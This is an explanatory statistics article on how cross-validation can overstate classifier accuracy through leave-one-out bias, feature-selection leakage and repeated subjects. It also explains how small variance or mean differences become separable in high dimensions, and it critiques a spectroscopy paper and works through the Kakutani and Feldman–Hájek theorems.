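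The opposite rule, which predicts the rarer class in the training data, is right for all 100 held-out samples, even though they are pure noise and the rule uses no features. This happens because removing a sample makes its class the rarer one in the remaining data.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) studied this effect in common classifiers in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (auROC), the probability that a randomly chosen sample of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen sample of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. In leave-one-out testing on random features and labels, logistic regression averaged an auROC of 0.23, while a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48.

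Logistic regression was affected most because its predictions stayed closest to the average label of the training set. The version tested includes a penalty that keeps coefficients small, so when the features are noise, it gives every sample nearly the same probability of belonging to a class, close to that class's share of the training data. Leaving out one of N samples shifts this share by only 1/(N − 1), but the shift always lowers the share of the left-out sample's class. If the predictions otherwise vary little, this shift is enough to put them in the wrong order.

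Larger test folds weaken the effect. Austin and colleagues built a dummy model that outputs the negative of the average training label, similar to the rule that names the rarer class. Its auROC was 1 when one sample was left out, but averaged 0.55 when 100 of the 250 to 300 samples were left out. The effect vanished when every fold had exactly the same class balance, so five-fold cross-validation with balanced folds, as in S1, avoids it.

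The bias also affects real data. Across 49 public data sets, the median auROC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when Austin and colleagues kept the class balance constant by also removing, at each step, one training sample of the class opposite to the held-out sample's. Scores changed little for models that separated the classes well. The bias can also mislead analysts who use leave-one-out to choose a model's settings, because it lowers the scores of strongly regularised models, whose predictions stay closest to the average.

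### How does feature selection leak the test labels?

Many analysts reduce thousands of features to a manageable number before they train a classifier. If they use all the labels to choose the features and only then cross-validate, they can get near-perfect held-out accuracy on noise. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give a well-known example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. It has 50 samples, 25 in each class, and 5,000 features of pure noise. The analyst proceeds as follows:

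1. Calculate the correlation of each feature with the class labels, using all 50 samples.
2. Keep the 100 features with the strongest correlations and discard the rest.
3. Cross-validate a classifier on these 100 features.

The cross-validated error of a nearest-neighbour classifier is about 3%, while its true error is 50%. In the first step, the analyst kept features that happened to agree with the labels across all 50 samples, including the ones later held out. The held-out labels therefore influenced the choice of features, even though the classifier never trains on the samples that test it in the third step.

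We can check the size of this effect with the averaging rule from the last section. Suppose one feature has standard deviation 1. We multiply its value in each sample by the label, +1 or −1, and call the sum of the N products S. For noise, Z = S/√N is a standard Gaussian, so Z² averages 1.

If one sample with product u is left out, the total over the training samples is S − u. When the rule classifies the left-out sample, this feature contributes (S − u)u = Su − u² in favour of the correct label. Given S, the average of u is S/N, because each sample supplies an equal share of the total on average. The average of u² is close to 1, so the feature's average contribution is about S²/N − 1 = Z² − 1.

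Without selection, Z² − 1 averages zero and the rule is right 50% of the time. Selection keeps the 100 features with the largest Z² out of 5,000, and in this top 2%, Z² averages about 7.2. Each selected feature therefore adds about 6.2 in favour of the correct label, with a random error of about √(50 × 7.2) = 19. Together, the 100 features add about 620, with a random error of about 190. This gives a leave-one-out accuracy above 99.9%, so an error of 3% is plausible for the less stable nearest-neighbour rule.

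For k selected features whose Z² has average A, the same steps give

apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(√(k/N) × (A − 1)/√A)

with Φ defined as before. The table applies this formula to 50 samples when the analyst always keeps 100 features.

| Noise features measured | Share kept | Average Z² of those kept | Apparent leave-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 50% | 1.9 | 81% |
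| 500 | 20% | 3.2 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4.4 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 7.2 | above 99.9% |

In every row, the classifier uses 100 features and has a true accuracy of 50%. Only the number of discarded features changes. A reader who knows just that the classifier uses 100 features can't tell how much selection has inflated the score.

More features make the problem worse because they include stronger chance correlations. The correlation between a noise feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and the probability that it exceeds a value t falls roughly as exp(−Nt²/2). Among p features, the expected number above t is therefore about p × exp(−Nt²/2). This equals one when

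t ≈ √(2 ln p / N)

which is roughly the largest correlation to expect by chance. With 50 samples, it is 0.43 for 100 features, 0.58 for 5,000 and 0.74 for a million. These values run slightly high, but they show that the largest correlation grows slowly with p. The classifier's score rises faster because it combines many such correlations.

More samples reduce the bias. If the analyst keeps 100 of 5,000 features but has 10,000 samples, the formula gives an apparent accuracy of 59%.

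*A Case Study*, a section of an online book, describes a researcher who made this mistake. The researcher had 75 samples in each of two classes and about 10,000 features, and wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. Several methods failed to reach 60% in cross-validation. The researcher then tested every feature separately for a difference between the classes and kept the 300 most significant. A plot of these features, compressed into two dimensions, showed the classes almost perfectly separated.

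In the book, random numbers put through the same steps produced a similar plot. The formula above gives an apparent accuracy of 99.9% for noise with these dimensions. The earlier scores below 60%, from methods that selected features inside the cross-validation, were more trustworthy.

In *Formal Analysis and Estimation of Chance in Datasets Based on Their Properties* (2021), Taha, Papariello and colleagues describe noticing the same problem in their own work. They wanted to use the activity of about 16,000 genes to predict how long 80 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, had survived after diagnosis. After selecting features, they cross-validated a simple regression model and found it was more than 97% accurate. Suspicious of this result, they replaced all the gene data with random numbers and repeated the procedure, and the accuracy was still about 95%.

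They then generated 1,000 random data sets with up to 1,000 samples, up to 1,000 features and between two and nine classes. They combined feature selection with a decision tree and ten-fold cross-validation, and many of the scores were high, partly because the classes differed in size. The score was the F-measure, which combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. A model that always predicts the largest class can do well on this measure. But even in another 1,000 data sets with classes of equal size, scores tended to rise with the ratio of features to samples.

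Any classifier's true accuracy on r equally sized classes of identical noise is 1/r, however many features there are. Chance correlations therefore can't inflate cross-validated accuracy on average unless information leaks from the test data into training. Taha and colleagues conclude that they can inflate results despite cross-validation. Leakage through feature selection would explain the inflation, but they don't make clear whether they repeated the selection within each fold.

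Their formula for predicting the scores also suggests that the features were picked using the test labels. It gives the share of all labels in the data set that the best of m random features would match by chance. For 100 samples in two equal classes and 1,000 features, this is about 66%, which is the score of a feature picked using every label. A feature picked without the test labels would match half of them on average. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured scores in the first 1,000 data sets, though differences in class size and in the number of classes explain some of this agreement.

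According to Taha and colleagues, Ambroise and McLachlan explained in 2002 that selecting genes on the whole data set makes the estimated error too optimistic, because the test samples are also used for the selection. The review *Genomic approaches in the management and treatment of breast cancer* calls it "absolutely critical" to keep the test sample out of the entire process that creates the classifier. It lists normalisation, filtering and gene selection among the steps to repeat for each sample.

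Some of these steps are riskier than others. If coin tosses decide the labels, a step that ignores the labels can't raise the expected accuracy, even if it uses the features of the test samples. For example, if an analyst normalises all the samples together, the held-out labels are still independent of everything used to build the classifier. Selecting genes by their correlation with the labels, including the held-out ones, breaks this independence. When the classes really differ, even a step that ignores the labels can bias the accuracy estimate, so repeating every step is safer.

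It is hard to say how many published results such errors affect. Taha and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Michiels and colleagues of seven studies that claimed to predict cancer outcomes from gene activity. Five of the seven predicted no better than chance, though leakage may not explain every failure. More recently, Ellis and Patel warned in *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage* that leakage may have inflated some results in the large literature based on biobanks, which store biological samples for research.

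### What if test samples have relatives in the training data?

Leakage can also occur without feature selection, when the same sample appears in both the training and the test data. A classifier that memorises its training data will label that sample correctly in the test. If a share d of the test samples also appear in the training data, and the classifier is right on half of the rest, its accuracy is d + (1 − d)/2. With identical classes, this is 75% when half the test samples are duplicates and 99% when 98% are.

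Several recordings of one person can act as near-copies, because they resemble each other and usually have the same class label. If an analyst splits the recordings at random, most people in the test set also appear in the training set. The classifier can then label a test recording by matching it to the same person's training recordings, without learning anything that applies to new people.

This kind of leakage becomes stronger with more features. Suppose every feature has measurement noise with variance 1, plus a personal offset that stays the same across a person's recordings and varies between people with variance 0.1. With p features, the squared distance between two recordings averages 2p for the same person and 2.2p for different people, so the gap is 0.2p. The standard deviation of one distance is about √(8p). With 10 features, the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is about 9,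 so the person is hard to recognise. With 1,000 features, the gap is 200 and the standard deviation is about 89. With 10,000 features, the gap is about seven standard deviations, and the nearest recording almost always comes from the same person.

Accuracy can look much higher when the training and test data include samples from the same person. *Classification of Parkinson's disease utilizing multi-edit nearest-neighbor and ensemble learning algorithms* analyses 1,040 speech samples, 26 from each of 40 people. Average accuracy was about 71% when the researchers left out one sample at a time, but about 55% when they also removed that person's other 25 samples from the training data.

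In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) measured how much of a classifier's accuracy came from recognising individuals. They recorded electrical brain activity from 10 people looking at faces and 10 others looking at houses, with 30 recordings per person. A linear classifier distinguished faces from houses with a cross-validated accuracy of 82.4%.

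They then formed new classes, each with five people who had seen faces and five who had seen houses. The classes no longer differed in the kind of picture people had seen, but each person's recordings stayed in one class. Across 1,000 such regroupings, accuracy averaged 78.5%. The classifier could therefore have reached most of its original accuracy without any difference between faces and houses. The original grouping still gave higher accuracy than about 95% of the regroupings, so the brain recordings probably contained some information about the pictures.

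Repeated stimuli can have the same effect as repeated recordings of a person. In another experiment, Jamalabadi and colleagues tried to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a digit or a letter. They showed the same ten digits and ten letters many times, so a classifier could learn the response to a particular symbol instead of a general difference between digits and letters. Average accuracy was 54.2%. When they mixed digits and letters equally in both classes but kept the recordings of each symbol together, it was 50.9%, a bias of under one point. Accounting for that bias reduced the number of sessions with significant results from 16 to 11 out of 38.

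In their simulations, the bias was larger with 100 features than with 10, and larger with two groups per class than with ten. Data from a few people can therefore produce a high score on identical classes, even if each person contributes hundreds of recordings.

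## How does a tiny difference in variance become near-perfect accuracy?

A classifier can also score 99% on apparent noise without memorisation, luck or leakage if the noise in one class varies slightly more than the noise in the other. This difference is nearly useless in a single feature, but a suitable rule can combine the small amount of evidence from every feature.

Suppose each sample has p independent Gaussian features with mean zero. Their standard deviation is 1 in class A and s in class B, where s is greater than 1, and the classes are equally common. With s = 1.1, the best possible classifier is 52.3% accurate when there is one feature and makes about one error per million samples when there are 5,000.

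### What does the ideal rule measure?

The ideal rule names the class in which the sample has the higher probability density. Because the features are independent, the logarithm of a sample's density is a sum with one term per feature. Apart from a constant that both classes share, a feature with value x contributes −x²/2 in class A and −x²/(2s²) − ln s in class B. Subtracting the first from the second and adding over all features gives

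log density in B − log density in A = ½(1 − 1/s²) × S − p ln s

where S = x₁² + … + xₚ² is the sum of squares. The ideal rule therefore needs only this one number from each sample. It chooses B when the difference is positive, which happens when S exceeds the threshold

T = p ln(s²) / (1 − 1/s²)

For s = 1.1, the threshold is 1.098p. With one feature, this gives the same crossing point as before, x² ≈ 1.098. The threshold always lies between the average values of S in the two classes, p and s²p.

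The boundary is a sphere around the common mean, with class A inside and class B outside. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) can draw this boundary because, unlike LDA, it fits a separate covariance to each class.

Michelucci and Venturini use the same rule in one of their simulations, but their equation for the threshold has the wrong sign. Its denominator is 1/σ₂² − 1/σ₁², where σ₂ is the larger standard deviation, so the threshold is negative, about −5,492 for 5,000 features and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1. A sum of squares can't be negative, so a rule with this threshold would put every sample in the same class and be 50% accurate. Their simulated accuracies approach 100%, so the code presumably used the positive value. They also call this threshold the LDA decision boundary, although the rule is quadratic.

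### Why does the overlap shrink with more features?

If x is a standard Gaussian variable, x² has mean 1 and variance 2. The variances of independent features add, so in class A the sum of squares has mean p and standard deviation √(2p). In class B, both are s² times as large. The distance between the two means, (s² − 1)p, grows in proportion to p, while the spread within each class grows only in proportion to √p.

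With 50 features and s = 1.1, the sum of squares averages 50 in class A and 60.5 in class B. The standard deviations are 10 and 12.1, so the classes overlap heavily. With 5,000 features, the averages are 5,000 and 6,050, and the standard deviations are 100 and 121. The distance between the averages is 100 times as large, but the spread is only 10 times as large.

The square root of S is the sample's length, its distance from the common mean. In class A, the length is close to √p, and its standard deviation is about 0.7 however many features there are. This is an example of concentration of measure. According to the theorem in *Gaussian Annulus Theorem*, a page of course notes, the probability that the length falls outside the range from √p − β to √p + β is at most 3exp(−cβ²), where c is a fixed positive constant and β is at most √p. A shell of fixed thickness can therefore hold nearly all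 the samples, even as its radius grows.

In high dimensions, few points drawn from a Gaussian fall near its centre, even though the density is highest there, because the volume available at distance r from the centre grows as r to the power p − 1. This leaves almost no volume near the centre, which Michelucci and Venturini compare to an orange that is nearly all peel. They write that in 1,024 dimensions, 99.9% of a solid ball lies in a paper-thin layer at its surface. This layer is the outer 0.7% of the radius, because 0.993 to the power 1,024 is about 0.001.

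Samples from class B lie near a larger shell, of radius s√p. For s = 1.1, the two radii are 7.1 and 7.8 with 50 features, and 70.7 and 77.8 with 5,000. The gap between the shells grows from 0.7 to 7.1, but the shells are no thicker. Michelucci and Venturini plotted the lengths of simulated samples with these standard deviations, and the two distributions overlapped strongly with 2 features and hardly at all with 5,000.

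To turn this into an accuracy, we can treat S as approximately Gaussian, which is reasonable when it is a sum of many terms. A threshold of 2s²p/(1 + s²) is the same number of standard deviations from both class means, and for a small gap it is close to the ideal threshold. For s = 1.1, it is 1.095p instead of 1.098p. Dividing its distance from the mean of class A by √(2p) gives

best possible accuracy ≈ Φ(√(p/2) × (s² − 1)/(s² + 1))

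with Φ defined as before. The table applies this formula to s = 1.1. For comparison, it also gives results for a flat boundary on the same data and for a shift in the mean, both explained below.

| Features p | Best accuracy, standard deviations 1 and 1.1 | Best flat boundary on the same data | Best accuracy for a mean shift of 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 51% | 53% |
| 50 | 68% | 51% | 64% |
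| 500 | 93% | 51% | 87% |
| 5,000 | above 99.99% | 51% | 99.98% |

The formula is accurate here even with few features. With two, it gives 53.8%, and the exact accuracy is 53.5%. The formula is less accurate when the gap is large and the features are few. If class B has three times the standard deviation of class A, the exact accuracy with ten features is 99%, but the formula gives 96%.

### Can one sample reveal its own noise level?

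A sample with many features contains many measurements of its own spread. If all its features have the same standard deviation, √(S/p) estimates that standard deviation with a relative error of about 1/√(2p). With 5,000 features, the error is 1%, so a single sample is enough to tell a standard deviation of 1 from one of 1.1. With 50 features, the error is 10%, as large as the difference between the two standard deviations.

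Image generators provide independent evidence of this. Diffusion models and similar generators start from noise and remove it step by step, usually with the current noise level as an input. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, asked whether a model could do without this input. They derived that the noise level inferred from a single known image mixed with noise at level t has a variance of about t²/(2p), the same law as above. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 values, so the error would be about 0.6% of the noise level.

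A simulation with 15,000 real images of this size also gave sharply concentrated estimates. When Sun and colleagues removed the noise level from the inputs of existing generators, most produced only slightly worse images, some produced better ones, and one variant failed badly.

Real measurements contain signal as well as noise, but the signal doesn't hide a difference in noise if it occupies few of the available dimensions. *The Geometry of Noise* (2026) analyses a signal confined to a known flat subspace with k of the p dimensions. The other p − k dimensions contain only noise, so the distance from the sample to the subspace, divided by √(p − k), estimates the noise level with a variance of order 1/p.

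The number of dimensions without signal matters more than the total number. In *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise level of simulated samples whose signal varied in only two dimensions. The estimates varied widely when the data had only those two dimensions, but were close together when the data had many more. A smooth spectrum with noise in every wavelength may resemble the data with many more dimensions. If so, a classifier could recognise a noisier detector from a single spectrum, even if the chemical signal varied greatly between samples.

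### How many features does a small gap need?

If the standard deviation in class B is s = 1 + δ, where δ is small, then (s² − 1)/(s² + 1) is approximately δ, and the best possible accuracy is about Φ(δ√(p/2)). This accuracy depends only on δ√p, so halving δ requires four times as many features for the same accuracy. The next table gives the number of features that the ideal rule needs to reach 99%.

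| Size of the gap | Features needed if the standard deviations differ by this share | Features needed if the means differ by this share of a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 4,600 | 8,700 |
| 1% | 109,000 | 216,000 |
| 0.1% | 10.8 million | 21.6 million |

In a spectrum of typical length, a difference in standard deviation can be too small to see in a plot and still allow near-perfect accuracy, but it can't be arbitrarily small. Michelucci and Venturini write that even infinitesimal differences may become perfectly separable in high-dimensional spaces, and that spectra usually have on the order of 1,000 intensity values. With 1,000 independent features, the best possible accuracy is 98% for a 10% gap in standard deviation, 86% for 5%, 59% for 1% and 51% for 0.1%.

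The theorem by Devroye and colleagues on total variation distance supports this scaling without using the Gaussian approximation for S. Its constants, 1/100 and 3/2, are too loose to predict an accuracy, but it confirms that a larger square root of p can make up for a smaller gap. Their paper also gives a sharper upper limit, based on a standard measure of how one distribution diverges from another. For s = 1.1, this limit implies that no classifier can reach 99% accuracy with fewer than about 225 features, and the ideal rule needs about 1,200.

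*Inner-product Kernels are Asymptotically Equivalent to Binary Discrete Kernels* (2019) derives the same scaling for an ideal test between two Gaussian classes with known parameters. Like the calculation above, it treats the test statistic as approximately Gaussian when the number of features, p, is large. A difference in covariance can shrink as 1/√p and still help to distinguish the classes. For a difference in means to help, the distance between the two mean vectors must not shrink toward zero as p grows, although the shift in each feature can shrink as 1/√p if the difference is spread evenly.

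This growth has limits. The calculation assumes that every new feature has independent noise and the same gap as the others. The next section covers what happens when these assumptions fail.

### When can a flat boundary use the difference?

A linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, can't accumulate a difference in variance across features. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If we scale the coefficients so that their squares add up to 1, the total has the same distribution as a single feature: Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1 in class A and s in class B. The classifier therefore does no better with p features than with one, and for s = 1.1 its best possible accuracy is 51.2% at every p.

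Squaring the features avoids this problem. A squared feature averages 1 in class A and s² in class B, so a difference in variance becomes a difference in means. A linear classifier given the squares as inputs could draw the ideal boundary, because the sum of squares is a linear function of them.

In *High-dimensional quadratic classifiers in non-sparse settings*, Aoshima and Yata (2015) simulated two Gaussian classes with equal means and between 8 and 4,096 correlated features. Every feature's variance was 50% larger in one class. Their classifiers estimated the means from 5 samples of one class and 10 of the other, but used the true variances and covariances. A linear rule's error stayed close to 50% regardless of the number of features, while three quadratic rules made fewer errors as the number grew.

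In another of their simulations, the variances in one class ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 across features, while every feature in the other class had a variance of 1.2. Some features varied more in the first class and others varied less, so part of the difference cancelled out in the total. A rule that compared the variance of each feature separately did better than one that used only the total. The ideal rule for independent features with equal means, which weights each squared feature by 1/σ_A² − 1/σ_B², also does better than the total. The plain sum of squares is ideal only when this weight is the same for every feature.

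Aoshima and Yata attributed the success of the quadratic rules to the different radii of two expanding spheres, a geometric picture they credited to work published in 2005. Michelucci and Venturini say their article explains "for the first time" why high dimensionality lets machine learning classify almost any spectroscopic data. Statisticians already knew the mechanism, so the article's contribution is to apply the idea to spectroscopy.

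A shift in the mean follows a parallel law, but here a flat boundary is ideal. Suppose every feature has standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean 0 in class A and d in class B. The sum of the features then has mean 0 in class A and pd in class B, with standard deviation √p in both. A threshold halfway between these means is d√p/2 standard deviations from each, so

best possible accuracy = Φ(d√p / 2)

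For Gaussian features this is exact, and it agrees with the formula for total variation distance that Devroye and colleagues quote for two Gaussians with the same covariance. The evidence again grows with √p, so halving the shift requires four times as many features. As the table shows, detecting a small shift takes about twice as many features as detecting a gap in standard deviation of the same relative size.

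Either kind of difference can be invisible when we compare samples in pairs. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) plots the distances between 200 points from two Gaussians in p = 1,000 dimensions, with centres 25 or 30 units apart. The typical distance between points from the same Gaussian is √(2p), or about 44.7, and it varies by about 1. With centres 25 apart, the typical distance between points from different Gaussians is clearly larger, at 51.2.

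The ideal flat boundary needs much less separation, reaching 99% accuracy when the centres are only 4.65 units apart. The typical distance between points from different classes is then 45.0 instead of 44.7, a change much smaller than the ordinary variation in these distances. A person comparing samples two at a time would see no difference, and a classifier that relies on distances to neighbours would also have trouble. The flat boundary succeeds because it uses only the direction in which the classes differ and ignores the noise in the other 999 directions.

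### What did the simulations with Gaussian noise find?

Michelucci and Venturini tested the effect in three simulations of independent Gaussian noise with equal means. In all three, they fixed one class's standard deviation at 1 and increased the other's.

Experiment N1 used 80% of the samples to train QDA and the rest to test it. The samples had 5, 10, 50 or 500 features, and the gap in standard deviation between the classes ranged from 0 to 2. Accuracy was about 50% without a gap and rose with both the gap and the number of features. With hundreds of features, a modest gap was enough for near-perfect accuracy. The formula gives a similar result. With 500 features, the ideal rule reaches 99% accuracy at a gap of about 0.16. Correlation between neighbouring features slowed the rise in accuracy, which a later section examines along with the limits of training.

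Experiment N2 used the ideal threshold on the sum of squares instead of a trained classifier, with 1,000 samples per class and between 30 and 5,000 features. Accuracy again started near 50% and approached 100% as the gap grew, faster with more features. This is the paper's cleanest evidence for the mechanism because the rule has no coefficients to fit and uses the true standard deviations, so it cannot memorise training samples or benefit from leakage.

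Experiment N3 used QDA again and varied the number of features from 1 to 5,000 for fixed gaps ranging from 0.1 to 2. Large gaps gave near-perfect accuracy with few features, as expected, since the exact accuracy with ten features is 99% when one standard deviation is three times the other. Small gaps needed many more features.

The plot for N3 stops at 100 features to keep the steeper curves readable. With 100 features and the smallest gap, 0.1, even the ideal rule is only 75% accurate. The paper's conclusion that classes with a small gap become highly separable therefore applies to larger numbers of features, which the plot leaves out. The theory supports this conclusion, since the ideal rule's accuracy for this gap rises to 98% at 1,000 features.

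### How small were the differences in the other simulations?

The paper also describes the differences in its remaining simulations as tiny or minute. Whether this is fair depends on how large the differences are relative to the noise, which is what matters for classification.

Experiment N4 used 50 features and 100 samples per class, with noise drawn from a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with one tail longer than the other. In one class, every feature had a location parameter of 10, a scale of 1 and a shape parameter (which controls the skew) of 0.5. In the other class, Michelucci and Venturini varied two of these parameters at a time. A random forest, a decision tree, k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression each approached 100% cross-validated accuracy over wide ranges of the parameters, and the random forest did so for the smallest changes. The paper concludes that tiny discrepancies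 in mean, spread or skewness are enough for near-perfect accuracy even with 50 features.

The experiment expresses each shift as a percentage of the location, which is 10, although the scale of the noise is only 1. A 5% shift is therefore 0.5, or about 0.54 standard deviations in every feature. With 50 features, the law for mean shifts gives a best possible accuracy of about 97%. The largest shift tested, 15%, is about 1.6 standard deviations. A 1% shift is only about 0.11 standard deviations, and the best possible accuracy is about 65%. If the location had been 1,000, with the same noise and absolute shifts, the percentages would have been 100 times smaller and the accuracies unchanged.

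The changes in spread were also large, up to 200%, which triples the scale. For Gaussian noise with 50 features, the ideal rule reaches 99% accuracy only when one class's standard deviation is about 60% larger than the other's. A 10% difference gives the 68% accuracy in the table above.

N4 does not isolate the effect of spread or skew either, because changing the scale or shape also changes the mean. The mean of a skew-normal distribution is its location plus an amount that depends on scale and shape. For a shape of 0.5, this amount is 0.36 times the scale, so doubling the scale raises the mean of every feature by 0.36. If the features are sampled independently, as described in the paper, a classifier with a flat boundary can reach about 82% accuracy by adding them up. For symmetric noise, where doubling the scale leaves the mean unchanged, the best flat boundary reaches only 58%.

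The same applies to skew. The largest change in the shape parameter was 800%, from 0.5 to 4.5, which raises each feature's mean by 0.42 and reduces its standard deviation from 0.93 to 0.63. A flat boundary can reach about 97% accuracy from these changes alone. This helps explain why logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary, did well in N4 when only scale and skew changed. Its success there is not evidence that linear classifiers can use a difference in variance.

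The other two experiments used simulated spectra. In S2, each spectrum was a single peak of height 1 with a random centre. At half height, the peaks were 7 units wide in one class and 9 in the other. There were 500 spectra per class and between 5 and 10,000 points per spectrum. Accuracy rose with the number of points for all four classifiers. Logistic regression and the random forest approached 100%, while the decision tree, limited to a depth of five, levelled off earlier. Michelucci and Venturini attribute this to weak signals at many points combining into a strong one.

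But S2 doesn't involve accumulating weak evidence in the way the noise experiments do, because its spectra contain no noise. The peaks have a Lorentzian shape, whose height L at position x is given by

1/L = 1 + 4(x − c)²/w²

where c is the centre and w the width. As a function of x, 1/L is a parabola, and its curvature depends only on the width. Three points determine a parabola, so an ideal rule can calculate the width exactly from any three points of the spectrum. The best possible accuracy in S2 is therefore 100% even with five points, the smallest number tested, and further points can't raise it.

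More points improve the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, which aren't given the formula for the peak. The area under a Lorentzian peak of height 1 is πw/2, which is 11.0 for the narrow peaks and 14.1 for the wide ones. This 29% difference may be hard to see when the peaks are plotted on top of one another. With closely spaced points, the sum of the intensities is proportional to the area and hardly depends on the peak's position, so a flat boundary can separate the classes. With widely spaced points, the sum depends strongly on whether a point happens to fall near the top of the peak. If the points evenly cover the range from 0 to 100, about 50 are enough for the sum to separate the two widths.

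Experiment S3 added Gaussian noise to every point, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both classes but a mean of 0 in one and 0.01 in the other. Each class again had 500 spectra, and all peaks were 7 units wide with randomly placed centres. The random forest reached about 100% accuracy with tens of points, while logistic regression approached it more slowly. K-nearest neighbours levelled off at 93–95%, and the decision tree at about 80%.

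The offset of 0.01, which the paper calls tiny, is small compared with the peak height of 1 but equals one standard deviation of the noise, so d = 1 in the law for mean shifts. Without the peak, a classifier could reach 69% accuracy with one feature, about 94% with ten and 99% with 22. The actual task was somewhat harder because the noise was added to a peak in an unknown position. Even 30 units from its centre, the peak has a height of 0.013, which is more than the offset. The position of the peak also strongly affects the distances between spectra, which may explain why k-nearest neighbours did less well.

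A difference of this size should therefore give high accuracy with tens of points. A shift equal to 1% of the noise's standard deviation, or 0.0001 in the units of S3, would be a stricter test of the claim about minute differences. With 1,000 points, the noise alone would limit accuracy to 56%, and reaching 99% would take about 216,000 points.

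## Does every small difference become separable as features are added?

Not every small difference becomes separable as features are added. In the last section's examples, the classes differed by the same amount on every feature, and each feature's noise was independent. If the differences shrink from feature to feature, or the features share noise, accuracy can level off far below 100% however many features the analyst adds.

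Michelucci and Venturini make the broader claim that in infinitely many dimensions, and to a good approximation in very many, "even the smallest difference" in mean or covariance makes two Gaussian distributions mutually singular. This means that some event has probability 1 in one class and 0 in the other, so an ideal rule that checks for this event never makes a mistake. The claim rests on the Feldman–Hájek theorem, but many small differences don't meet the theorem's conditions for singularity.

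### How does evidence from independent features combine?

Total variation distance has no simple formula for combining features. The Hellinger affinity, another measure of overlap, does. For two classes with densities f and g,

affinity ρ = ∫ √(f(x) g(x)) dx

It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they are mutually singular. If the features are independent, the density of a whole sample is the product of the densities of its features. The integral then splits into one factor per feature, so the affinities multiply:

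ρ = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₚ

The affinity also limits the error of the ideal rule, which is ½ ∫ min(f, g) for equally common classes. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the error is at most ρ/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit in the other direction, and together they are

½(1 − √(1 − ρ²)) ≤ error ≤ ½ρ

The error therefore approaches zero exactly when the affinity does.

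If every feature has the same affinity r, below 1, the affinity of p features is r to the power p, and the error falls at least exponentially as p grows. For standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, r is 0.9977. With 1,000 features, the affinity is 0.104, so the ideal rule misclassifies at most 5.2% of samples. Every additional 1,000 features divides this limit by nearly ten.

### When do infinitely many small differences add up?

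Shizuo Kakutani settled this question for independent features in 1948. In his theorem, two distributions are "equivalent" if they give probability zero to the same events, even if they are otherwise very different.

Kakutani proved that if the features in an infinite sequence are independent and the two classes are equivalent in each feature, then their distributions over the whole sequence are either equivalent or mutually singular. They are equivalent if the infinite product ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃… is positive and mutually singular if it is zero. The product is positive exactly when the sum of the terms 1 − ρₖ is finite.

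For Gaussian features with equal variances, a mean shift of dₖ standard deviations gives an affinity of exp(−dₖ²/8). The outcome therefore depends on the sum of the squared shifts,

D² = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

and the best possible accuracy is Φ(D/2), which is the law for mean shifts from the last section with unequal shifts allowed. If D² is infinite, accuracy approaches 100%. If D² is finite, accuracy levels off.

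If the shift in feature k is 1/k standard deviations, the squared shifts 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so D is 1.28 and accuracy can't exceed 74%. The first feature alone gives 69% and the first ten give 73%. The infinitely many remaining features add less than one percentage point, although the class means differ in every one of them.

A shift of 1/√k shrinks more slowly, and the sum of its squares, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. The classes therefore become perfectly separable (mutually singular) in the limit, but the sum grows only like the logarithm of p, so reaching 99% accuracy takes about 1.4 billion features.

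If the classes' standard deviations differ by a small fraction δₖ in feature k, then 1 − ρₖ is about δₖ²/4, so separability again depends on the sum of the squared differences. With differences of 10% in the first feature, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, the inequality above implies that accuracy stays below 55% for any number of features.

### What does the Feldman–Hájek theorem require?

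Jacob Feldman and Jaroslav Hájek independently proved in 1958 that any two Gaussian distributions are either equivalent or mutually singular, even if their features are correlated. Santoro, Waghmare and Panaretos (2026), in *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon*, give the exact conditions. Let the classes have means m₁ and m₂ and covariances S₁ and S₂. They are equivalent if all three of these conditions hold, and mutually singular if any one fails:

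1. The square roots of S₁ and S₂ have the same range, meaning that they can produce the same set of vectors.
2. The difference m₁ − m₂ lies in this range.
3. S₁ = S₂^½ (I + H) S₂^½, where I is the identity, I + H is positive and H is a Hilbert–Schmidt operator, which means that the squares of its eigenvalues have a finite sum.

These conditions are easier to understand when both classes vary along the same uncorrelated directions. Condition 2 then requires the squared mean shifts, each measured in standard deviations along its direction, to have a finite sum. Condition 3 requires the same of the squared relative differences in variance. Condition 1 rules out, for example, a direction in which only one class varies.

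The theorem applies to vectors of finite length, but a sample with infinitely many features of equal variance has infinite length. Dividing feature k by k makes the length finite without changing the accuracy an ideal rule can achieve.

Michelucci and Venturini's claim is true for one important kind of difference, the fixed gap in spread from the last section. Santoro and colleagues consider an infinite-dimensional Gaussian vector multiplied by √(1 + ε). Every eigenvalue of H then equals ε, so the sum of squares is infinite for any ε above zero, and the original and scaled distributions are mutually singular. Correlation doesn't change the result, because an ideal rule can first transform the features into uncorrelated ones.

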